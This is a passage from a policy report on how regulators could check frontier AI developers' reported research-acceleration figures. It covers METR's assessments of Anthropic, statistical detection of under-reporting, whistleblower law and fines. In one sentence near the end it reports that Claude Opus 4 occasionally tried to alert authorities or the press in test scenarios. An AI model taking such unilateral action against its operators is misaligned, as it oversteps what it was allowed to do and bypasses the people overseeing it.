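Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so the amount a developer devotes to experiments affects how fast it can progress. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of computing power as relatively straightforward for companies to track. They also suggest tracking the share of research spending that goes on capital, such as chips, rather than on people. Governments could collect both figures confidentially, and outsiders could roughly estimate the first from public sources.

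The total of these figures is hard to falsify because they must account for every hour of every chip, and an assessor can compare the total with suppliers' invoices and electricity use. The categories are easier to falsify, since a developer could label experiments as product testing or count the computing that AI research agents use as customer service. The software that assigns jobs to chips records who started each job and what program it ran, so an assessor could check a random sample of jobs against their labels.

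It is harder to decide what a rise in computing power means. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

Research labour includes the work of both people and AI. Suppose AI doubles the effective labour and the company doubles its research computing to keep up. Progress then doubles, but the extra labour alone would have raised it by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. On this accounting, AI explains 46% of the increase. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research computing in step with AI's contribution. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the company's acceleration from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half.

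METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about the computing power used to test ideas. A more serious problem for Tadepalli's division is that AI may have caused the extra spending. If Anthropic bought more computing power because its AI could generate more experiments worth running, it would not have made the purchase without AI, so the resulting progress belongs in the acceleration figure under a definition that compares the company with itself without AI. If it would have bought the computing power anyway, perhaps because investors had given it more money, the progress does not belong in that figure. An assessor can't tell which happened from purchase orders, but might be able to from the memos in which managers justified them.

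### Scores on a capability index

A capability index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, so an assessor can follow a developer's progress over several years. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed. The index measures the models' total improvement, whatever the cause, so the assessor has to find out separately how much of it came from AI.

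A developer could lower the figure mainly by choosing which models to score and when. It could leave out models it uses only internally, test them with less computing than its researchers give them, or date a model from its public release, months after staff began using it. METR used the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which Brinsa considers among the most useful data in the assessment. An assessor can verify such dates from account permissions and training records.

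Keeping some test questions secret would make it harder to prepare a model for the index, much as driving on ordinary roads defeated Volkswagen's software. The assessor could also give an internal model new tasks, using the same tools and settings as researchers, and compare the results with the scores on file. But tests lose their value once models solve nearly all of them. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less confidence in its own assessment in its August risk report, partly because its most concrete task-based tests were reaching this point.

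Chan and colleagues conclude that no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly, and recommend using several together. Using several also makes under-reporting harder. A developer that reported flat index scores and low automation would have trouble explaining why its agents' computing use had tripled.

### METR's objections in May

In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone.

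METR found a gap in Anthropic's argument as well as faults in the staff survey. Anthropic had considered whether AI could fully automate research, but not whether AI might substantially speed up research well before then. Such a gap could make a developer's answer misleadingly reassuring even if every fact in it were correct. The report's summary of the survey had also counted one missing response as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, for example, one response changes the result by five percentage points.

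METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. The absence of such reports is weak evidence at best for a model used mainly inside a company. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's case also relied heavily on unpublished material, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this material through earlier work with the company, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

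Two reviewers can find this sort of fault in a few weeks without measuring acceleration, if they can compare a developer's conclusions with the data behind them. METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people, ask more precise questions, and publish other evidence that would give earlier warning. Anthropic was due to revise the report in response.

### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

METR went much further in its next assessment, which it conducted from 12 August to 29 October 2026. thezvi quotes its list of the material Anthropic supplied, which included:

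- benchmark scores for internal models;
- historical data on the efficiency of the company's training methods;
- computing use in many areas of training;
- staff numbers, and records of which people had contributed to progress;
- spending on running AI agents;
- staff surveys by team, and about 15 interviews with key employees.

Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. According to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR could therefore examine the scores and how Anthropic had produced them, but it couldn't check them by running the models on its own tasks.

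METR's main calculation used index scores from before and after October 2025 and produced the 1.9x figure. Brinsa explains that the figure's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR varied its assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is almost no speed-up, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

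After weighing this calculation with the rest of the evidence, METR's staff judged, though not unanimously, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, and the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. But some growth rates had risen again recently, and index scores had sometimes understated how much more useful the models were in practice.

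To judge how much of the speed-up came from AI, METR relied heavily on interviews and on ruling out other causes. One researcher said staff now tested many more ideas, and that before AI they had skipped some experiments because each took a day or two to code. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. METR estimated, with a great deal of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, an estimate that Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports.

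If AI's share was 80%, the earlier method converts the 1.9 ratio to an acceleration of about 1.6x. At the same share, the two ends of the confidence interval give about 1.4x and 2.1x. If AI's share was less than half, as Tadepalli argues, the central figure falls to about 1.3x or lower. Under the four-step schedule of duties, a developer at 1.6x would have the first duty and one at 1.3x would have none, so the outcome would depend on a disagreement about causes that competent analysts have not resolved.

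Readers can't examine much of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose where a redaction affected its conclusions. METR did so partly through a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the redactions also limited how METR could present more detailed estimates.

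The redactions matter a great deal to outside experts, who might otherwise find an error that both METR and the company had missed, but less to a regulator that can read the full version of about 100 pages. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

A newer arrangement gives METR better access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk staff. They can publish without prior approval, but limited categories of information, such as customer data and details of how models are built, can be redacted. Those terms would let an assessor run an internal model on new tasks and look up records that nobody had selected for it. They would not guarantee access to every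 document, and a description of what makes research faster could easily fall within one of the categories subject to redaction.

### One risk report in two versions

The most direct evidence about reporting came from METR's comparison of the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But that version also included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

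METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public version said "less than two", and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was arguably accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high. But readers of the public version could not have known whether Anthropic had 1.3 or 1.97 in mind, or that it considered a figure above 2 plausible.

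The difference matters because Anthropic has set a threshold for acceleration that is meant as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. In its amended S-1, by contrast, Anthropic told investors that it might reach the threshold soon.

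The two statements are compatible, because METR called a crossing plausible and Anthropic said only that it had not found one. Investors who read both still wouldn't know which figure Anthropic considered most likely, how wide its range was, or what result would have reversed its conclusion. A reporting rule could require developers to disclose all three and to file their internal estimates unchanged, including any argument for a higher figure. After METR's assessment appeared, Sam McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace and of where it stood against its policy.

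### Measuring to within a tenth

Better measurement should make smaller understatements detectable. In the base case of the worked example, the detection probability for an understatement e is 5e², and developers gain by reporting just under 2.0x if their true figure is below about 2.32x. Suppose an assessor made detection ten times as sensitive. The probability would be 50e², and the gain from under-reporting would reach zero where

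1,000 × 50e² = 500, so e² = 0.01 and e = 0.10.

Only developers between 2.00x and 2.10x would then gain. But an assessor would need very precise estimates to achieve this. Suppose its estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors, and the regulator penalises a developer when the outside estimate exceeds the reported figure by more than a set margin. To wrongly penalise no more than 5% of developers whose reports are correct, the margin has to be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the errors. An understatement equal to the margin has a 50% chance of detection. The $1 billion penalty is twice the cost of the obligation, so under-reporting by that much no longer saves the developer money on average.

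| Standard deviation of the assessor's errors | Chance of detecting an understatement of 0.1 | Band in which under-reporting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 51% | 2.00x to 2.10x |
| 0.10 | 26% | 2.00x to 2.16x |
| 0.20 | 13% | 2.00x to 2.33x |
| 0.33 | 9% | 2.00x to 2.54x |

METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.33. Errors that large would make the band wider than in the base case and more than five times the target of 0.10. The calculation also assumes that an honest developer's figure is exactly right. If the developer's errors were as large as the assessor's and independent of them, the margin would have to rise from 0.54 to 0.77 to protect the developer.

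More data would help only up to a point. Reducing the standard deviation from 0.33 to 0.06 would take about 30 times as many independent measurements, and the true figure might change every few months. More measurements also wouldn't show which assumption about task difficulty is right, and METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on that assumption alone. As of late 2026, outside estimates of acceleration are therefore much too imprecise to support a detection rule of 50e².

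A developer under-reports when it files a figure lower than its best evidence supports, so an assessor can detect under-reporting much more precisely by looking for the developer's own estimate. If an internal memo puts the figure at 2.2x and the company files 1.99x, the assessor only has to find the memo and establish that the company had no good reason to prefer the lower number. METR used this kind of check when it compared the two August reports, and found a difference in wording that no benchmark could have revealed.

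A regulator could make the comparison easier by prescribing the calculation. It might require every developer to report the growth of its scores on a named index since a fixed date, counting each model from the day most of the developer's staff could use it. An assessor with the same records could repeat the calculation and should get almost exactly the same answer, so even an understatement of 0.05 would stand out. The result would measure acceleration less accurately because it would include progress that had nothing to do with AI. The developer would still separately file its best estimate of AI's contribution and explain its reasoning.

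Developers would adapt to both checks. A prescribed index would give them a reason to make models that score poorly on it, or to give a new model to many small groups of staff without reaching the majority that starts the clock. Checks on internal estimates would give managers a reason to stop asking for them. A rule could require researchers to prepare and sign an estimate every quarter, but they might learn which number their managers preferred. If a higher estimate came up only in conversation, the assessor would have to hear about it from someone who was there.

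## Protecting and rewarding employees who report understatement

The people who prepare a developer's internal estimate can often also see the figure the company files, so they may notice an understatement too small for any outside measurement to reveal.

In the worked example, the detection probability for an understatement e is 5e², which is tiny when e is small. Now suppose that several employees know both figures, and let r be the chance that at least one of them tells the regulator. The detection probability becomes

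r + (1 − r) × 5e².

The penalty is twice the cost of the obligation, so under-reporting is not profitable at any size once r reaches 50%. The table gives r and the band in which under-reporting is still profitable.

| Employees who know both figures | If each has a 2% chance of reporting | If each has a 5% chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | r = 6%, 2.00x to 2.31x | r = 14%, 2.00x to 2.29x |
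| 10 | r = 18%, 2.00x to 2.28x | r = 40%, 2.00x to 2.18x |
| 30 | r = 45%, 2.00x to 2.13x | r = 79%, no band |

These figures depend on the assumption that employees decide independently. In practice they talk to one another, and a threat or a reassuring explanation from management could stop all of them from reporting. Also, few people would risk their careers to report a difference as small as 0.02.

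A legislature has three main ways to make employees more likely to report. It can protect them from retaliation by letting someone who loses her job for reporting sue for reinstatement or compensation. This limits her losses but gives her no financial reason to come forward. It can set up a secure channel to a recipient who understands the evidence, since a lawyer at a general enforcement agency may not be able to tell whether two estimates of acceleration conflict. Or it can pay employees whose information leads to a penalty.

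### What rewards have done in finance

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It credited employees with exposing about 17% of the frauds, compared with about 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was public, the employee reported losing their job, leaving under pressure or having their duties changed significantly.

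Some evidence from health care suggests that rewards lead more employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The government pays for much of American health care, so these rewards are often available in that industry. Employees exposed 41% of the health-care frauds and 14% of those in other industries. Other differences between the industries could explain part of the gap. For example, a false medical bill may be easier to recognise than a false balance sheet.

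Rewards may also deter companies from misreporting. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced federal rewards for exposing securities fraud. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, 2022) compared companies where the act made rewards available for the first time with companies where employees could already earn them under state laws because state pension funds owned shares. It estimated that the act made accounting fraud 12% to 22% less likely at the newly covered companies, relative to the others. That reduction is worthwhile but leaves most of the fraud in place, and the estimate is uncertain because nobody can count undetected frauds.

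Under the SEC program that Dodd-Frank created, a whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected if she volunteers original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. She can remain anonymous by filing through a lawyer. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including about $255 million to 47 people in fiscal year 2024.

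Similar awards could outweigh even an AI engineer's losses from reporting. Suppose that $400 million of the $1 billion penalty in the worked example is a fine, and the rest is lost business and reputation. The minimum award would be $40 million. If reporting would cost the engineer $3 million in pay and shares, she would gain on average if her chance of receiving the award were above 7.5%. But a small fine would produce a small award, or none. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), California's attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation, so a case about one violation would not meet the SEC's minimum for granting an award.

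### Weak claims and bypassed managers

Rewards attract weak claims. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. Most tips earn nothing, but staff still have to sort through them. However, Dyck and colleagues found no sign that rewards had increased frivolous lawsuits, and the SEC can now bar people who repeatedly file frivolous award applications.

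An AI regulator would probably receive far fewer tips, because so few people know a frontier developer's internal estimates. It would have more trouble with sincere mistakes. A researcher might report that the company ignored her estimate of 2.3x, unaware that colleagues had found an error in it and had good reason to prefer 1.9x. The regulator would need staff who could read both analyses and decide which was the company's best evidence.

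Another objection is that employees will go straight to the government when their managers might have corrected the figure within days. To discourage this, the SEC gives an employee who reports internally and then goes to the agency within 120 days credit from the earlier date, and using the internal channel can increase her award. In the agency's annual reports from around 2020, roughly three-quarters or more of the insiders who received awards had first raised the problem internally or believed their supervisors already knew. Whistleblowers who didn't receive awards may have behaved differently. However, in 2018 the Supreme Court limited Dodd-Frank's protection from retaliation to people who have reported to the SEC, which makes telling only a manager riskier.

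A 120-day period would be too long if AI research acceleration were rising by 0.25x a month, as in the earlier example, because the true figure would rise by about 1.0x while the company investigated. A program for AI could use a shorter period, perhaps 30 days, and reduce awards for people who delay reporting in the hope of a larger fine.

### An engineer who knows about 2.3x

Suppose an engineer at a large developer in San Francisco knows that her company reported 1.9x when its best internal estimate was 2.3x. Nobody has been hurt, and she can't point to a clear danger. Whether the law protects her depends on her job, where the company reported the figure, and whether the false report broke a law.

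California's SB 53 gives its main protections to "covered employees". *Labor Code section 1107* defines them as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. An engineer who measures research productivity could easily fall outside this group. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the definition as ambiguous. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

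California's SB 53 protects covered employees who reveal either a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. The engineer has no evidence of danger, so the act protects her only if she reveals a violation.

An employee who knows that her company reported a 1.9x speedup in AI research when the true figure was higher may have a violation of SB 53 to report if the company's safety framework sets a threshold at 2x. The law forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Reporting 1.9x could hide that the company had crossed the threshold. If the framework has no such threshold, the false figure would break this rule only if the company had tied it to another commitment in the framework. The law also bans false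 statements about catastrophic risk, but the company could argue that a figure for research speed isn't a statement about catastrophic risk.

An engineer's legal protection depends less on her job when she reports a violation. LawAI explains that all employees are protected when they report violations of SB 53, provided that California law governs their employment contracts. California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who reasonably believe that their employer has broken a law and who report it to a government agency. An engineer who suffers retaliation could sue for damages, a court order and her legal fees.

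Developers must also give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. They must update the reporting employee every month on the investigation and inform officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses. SB 53's list of outside recipients includes the attorney general and federal authorities but not Cal OES, which receives developers' confidential risk summaries and could compare them with an employee's account. The attorney general must start publishing yearly summaries of whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Until then, outsiders have little way of knowing how often employees use these protections.

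European rules protect more people, but the engineer would again have to be reporting a breach of the law. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and people who help a whistleblower. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason. These protections have applied to reports of AI Act infringements since 2 August 2026. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, runs an encrypted channel for anonymous reports, so a whistleblower can reach technical specialists directly.

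The engineer would have a strong case if the company had given the 1.9x figure in response to a formal request from the European Commission, because the AI Act penalises incorrect or misleading answers. Her case would be much weaker if the figure appeared only in a blog post or a Californian filing. Her location is also an obstacle, because EU countries apply the directive through their own laws. An employee in San Francisco can't count on it, and neither can colleagues in London or Zurich, where several developers have research offices.

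### The federal bill

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It would protect reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI, violations of federal law connected with AI, and failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An employee would need only a reasonable belief that her report was true, so she would still be protected if she made an honest mistake. If she won a retaliation case, she would get her job back and receive twice her lost pay, plus damages, but the bill offers no reward for reporting.

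The bill as introduced probably wouldn't protect the engineer if her company had reported 1.9x only to California, because she knows of no danger and no federal law required the figure. She would be in a stronger position if the company had knowingly given the false figure to a federal agency, which can be a crime, or to investors, which might be securities fraud. In the investor case, the SEC's existing whistleblower protections and rewards could apply.

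Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want it to cover violations of state AI laws too, which would decide the engineer's case if the company had violated SB 53. They would also remove the words "failure to appropriately respond", because an employer could cite even a cosmetic response to argue that the employee had no protection. Removing them would help someone with evidence of a danger, but not the engineer.

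Some other proposals would make retaliation easier to prove or less damaging. If an employer punished someone within 90 days of a report, the law would presume retaliation unless the employer could show otherwise. If labor officials found reasonable cause to suspect retaliation, they could ask a court to let the employee keep her job during the case. The law would also protect employees who went public after official channels had failed.

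Gitau and colleagues also want to protect outside evaluators. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work, and METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments, so the METR employees with office space at Anthropic would probably have no protection against retaliation by Anthropic. Narrow definitions have excluded whistleblowers before. By 2010, the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries.

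The bill was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley had tried to pass it in late September by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes nearly identical protections that he and Senator Chris Coons proposed in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither the bill nor the amendment passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill. They will have an ally in Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and won a House seat in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists AI whistleblower protections among his plans.

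Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act could do more for the engineer. She is adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement to the bill, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If those requirements covered the acceleration figure, reporting a false figure would violate federal law, and Grassley's bill would protect the engineer without amendment. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the original FRONTIER Act would have moved frontier safety rules from the states to the federal government. That change could have removed the California violation the engineer relies on. Trahan's revision would override only state laws that are less strict.

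A legislature that required acceleration reports could explicitly protect any employee who reasonably believes that a reported figure is lower than the company's best evidence supports, whether or not the employee can show any danger.

### Shares, secrets and small teams

Even with that protection, the engineer could lose a lot of money. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity (shares or similar rights). The federal bill would award her twice her lost pay, but it doesn't mention equity, and courts have not settled whether shares an employee has yet to earn count. If half her pay is in shares and a court leaves them out, doubling the other half would only replace her normal income. She would also miss any rise in the value of the shares, which could be worth far more than her salary at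 a company about to go public.

Companies have also used equity to discourage criticism. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned because he refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Grassley's bill would prevent companies from enforcing such agreements against protected disclosures. But many employees don't know which agreements are enforceable, and some will stay silent to be safe. An SEC rule therefore forbids companies from impeding reports to the agency in any way, including through confidentiality agreements, and Gitau and colleagues want the same rule for AI. They also propose temporary work permits for whistleblowers on employer-sponsored visas, who could lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their jobs.

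Anonymity offers limited protection in a small team. If only ten people received the 2.3x estimate and the regulator asked about that number, the company would suspect all ten and could check who had opened the file. The regulator could hide the tip by asking every developer for its internal estimates on a fixed schedule. It could then find the discrepancy in the company's own records without revealing that anyone had reported it.

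To support her claim, the engineer may need to hand over documents that contain trade secrets. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets confidentially to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the false figure broke no law, she could lack this immunity as well as protection from retaliation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, the nonprofit that published the analysis by Gitau and colleagues, runs a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The service could help her find out whether the two estimates really conflict before she takes any risk.

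Automation may reduce the number of people who could report understatement. If AI agents gather the data, run the analysis and draft the report, perhaps only three people, instead of thirty, will see both figures. If each had a 5% chance of reporting, r would fall from 79% to 14%, and under-reporting would again be worthwhile up to 2.29x. The agents' logs would remain, but someone would have to know to look for them. AI systems might sometimes report wrongdoing themselves. Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 occasionally tried to alert authorities or the press in test scenarios involving serious misconduct. But the developer trains and deploys these systems, so a regulator can't rely on them to report independently.

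A law could instead require the developer to send both the internal estimate and the reported figure to a minimum number of technical staff, each with a direct channel to the regulator. Those people would need enough time and access to the logs to understand how the agents had produced the estimate. Otherwise, they could tell whether the two figures matched but not whether the internal estimate was right.

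## Penalties for false, missing or late reports

An employee's tip or an assessor's finding deters under-reporting only if the developer then loses something, and the penalty has to be for filing a false figure rather than for exceeding the threshold. Suppose the worked example also included a $300 million fine. If the fine is for exceeding 2.0x, an accurate report costs the developer $800 million instead of $500 million, and the band in which under-reporting pays widens from 0.32 to 0.40. If the fine is for filing a false figure, the penalty for doing so rises from $1 billion to $1.3 billion, and the band shrinks from 0.32 to 0.28.

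Some laws penalize both lying and the violation that an honest report would reveal. Under California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer can owe up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework and up to another $1 million for lying about it. Suppose a developer has passed one of its framework's thresholds without putting the promised safeguards in place. If fines are set at the maximum, it owes $1 million if it admits this and $2 million if it lies and is caught, so lying carries the lower expected fine whenever the chance of discovery is below 50%.

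### How large the penalty has to be

The economist Gary Becker set out the general condition in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A person who cares only about money breaks a rule when the gain exceeds the probability of punishment times its size. To deter an under-report, the penalty therefore has to exceed the value of the obligation divided by the detection probability. With the $500 million obligation and the detection rule of 5e², that gives:

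| Understatement to deter | Detection probability | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 50% | $1 billion |
| 0.20 | 20% | $2.5 billion |
| 0.10 | 5% | $10 billion |
| 0.05 | 1.25% | $40 billion |

A regulator relying on penalties alone would thus need a penalty of $10 billion, about 60% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, to narrow the band from 0.32 to 0.10. No finite penalty closes the band completely, because the smallest understatements are almost impossible to detect.

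Becker pointed out that catching offenders is expensive while fining them costs little, so in theory a government could save money by catching few and fining them heavily. This works badly when the evidence is unreliable. Suppose a regulator relies on outside estimates and penalises 5% of the developers whose reports are correct. With a $10 billion penalty, an honest developer would face an expected loss of $500 million, as much as the obligation itself. A penalty that large is fair only if the regulator has to prove what the company knew.

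American tax law grades penalties by fault. A taxpayer who underpays through negligence generally owes an extra 20% of the underpayment, and one who commits fraud owes an extra 75%. A law on reporting AI capability gains could likewise set a moderate penalty for a careless estimate and a severe one for a company that reported a lower figure than its own records contained, with no good reason to reject the higher one.

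### Fines in the current AI laws

| Law | What it penalises | Maximum fine | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the developer's safety framework | $1 million per violation | No violation if the statement was in good faith and reasonable |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same |
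| Illinois SB 315 | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same |
| EU AI Act | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request from the European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Intent or negligence |

Even if detection were certain, a $1 million fine would not outweigh a $500 million obligation. An attorney general would need to prove 500 separate violations for the fines to equal the obligation. Earlier versions of both states' laws set higher fines. According to the California Assembly analysis of SB 53, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the exception for good-faith statements. New York's original limits were $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. A column in the New York Law Journal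 (2025) calls the new stakes "modest" and reports that the governor pressed for the reduction. The old limits would hardly have changed the calculation, since $30 million is 6% of the obligation.

The good-faith exception protects a developer's statement only if it was both honest and reasonable. But estimates of acceleration leave a lot of room for reasonable disagreement. If one team at a company calculates 2.3x and another produces a respectable analysis that gives 1.9x, the company can file 1.9x and defend it. To overcome that defence, an attorney general would probably need messages showing that managers chose the lower figure because of what it would save.

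Leaving something out is safer for a developer than stating something false. According to the National Law Review, the original RAISE Act also banned knowing "omissions", but the ban in the amended text from the New York State Senate does not include that word. If a developer reports a figure without disclosing that it excludes its strongest internal model, the figure might still count as misleading, but the ban does not cover a developer that gives no figure, because it has made no statement. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue over false statements, so a developer also benefits if that office has other priorities.

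The EU rule is much stronger as written. The European Commission's *Article 101* covers incomplete answers as well as false ones, and a company can be fined for negligence alone. If Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in each of four quarters, the maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion. A penalty of that size would reduce the band in the worked example to 0.22. The actual maximum would be lower for a fast-growing company, because the law uses turnover from the previous financial year. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* sets out a separate, smaller maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving misleading information to national authorities.

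The larger fine has been available since 2 August 2026, but a developer can be fined over its answers to the Commission only after the Commission has asked a question. The Commission's first formal requests, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned security and copyright, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. The Commission also describes technical discussions with providers as its first tool of choice for checking compliance. If it requested a developer's internal estimates of acceleration, the EU fine would apply to under-reporting more directly than any of the American laws do.

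### When a developer files nothing, or files late

A regulator can see at once that a report is missing, so the penalty only has to exceed what the developer saves by not filing. In the worked example, a fine slightly above $500 million would be enough. But if the fine is $1 million, a developer above 2.0x can skip the report and pay the fine instead of lying.

Reporting late can be nearly as valuable. If the $500 million pays for a year of compliance, each day of delay saves the developer about $1.4 million. From 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the state charge a large developer $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement or leaving false information in one uncorrected. That may be enough for a statement that covers ownership and contact details. But at the same rate, the penalty for filing an acceleration report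 a year late would be $365,000, far less than the $500 million the delay could save.

A legislature could treat any developer that has not filed as if it had reported the highest level on the schedule. The developer would then owe every duty until it filed, so it would gain nothing by waiting, and the legislature would not have to calculate the right fine.

The rule also has to define when a report becomes due. Listed American companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of determining that it matters to investors (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, 2026). Under such a rule, a company can delay its report by taking longer to decide. New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough facts to support a reasonable belief that it has. A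 deadline for reporting acceleration could similarly run from the first credible internal estimate above a threshold, whether or not management has accepted it.

### Losses from customers and investors

Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), studied 585 companies that American authorities pursued for financial misrepresentation. They estimated that damage to the companies' reputations cost more than 7.5 times as much as all the legal penalties combined. If AI developers faced similar losses, low fines might be less of a problem.

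Pollution cases suggest that damage to a developer's reputation would add little to the legal penalties for under-reporting. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that companies' losses in market value were about the size of their legal penalties, so little or none of the loss came from damage to reputation. A likely reason is that a polluter harms its neighbours, while a company that falsifies its accounts harms the people who do business with it. A developer that under-reports acceleration deceives the regulator and the public, but its customers still get a product that works, perhaps better than they expected, so its case is probably closer to pollution than to false accounting.

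Investors have stronger legal remedies. A company that sells shares to the public is liable for material misstatements and omissions in its registration statement, which for most American companies is the S-1. Investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If a developer sold $20 billion of shares and a misstatement caused them to fall by 10%, investors could claim up to $2 billion. Claims over most later statements are harder to win, because investors must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

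An estimate of acceleration is partly an opinion, which complicates these cases. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion. The statement "we believe our acceleration is below 2x" could therefore be misleading if the company didn't mention that its own analysts had concluded otherwise.

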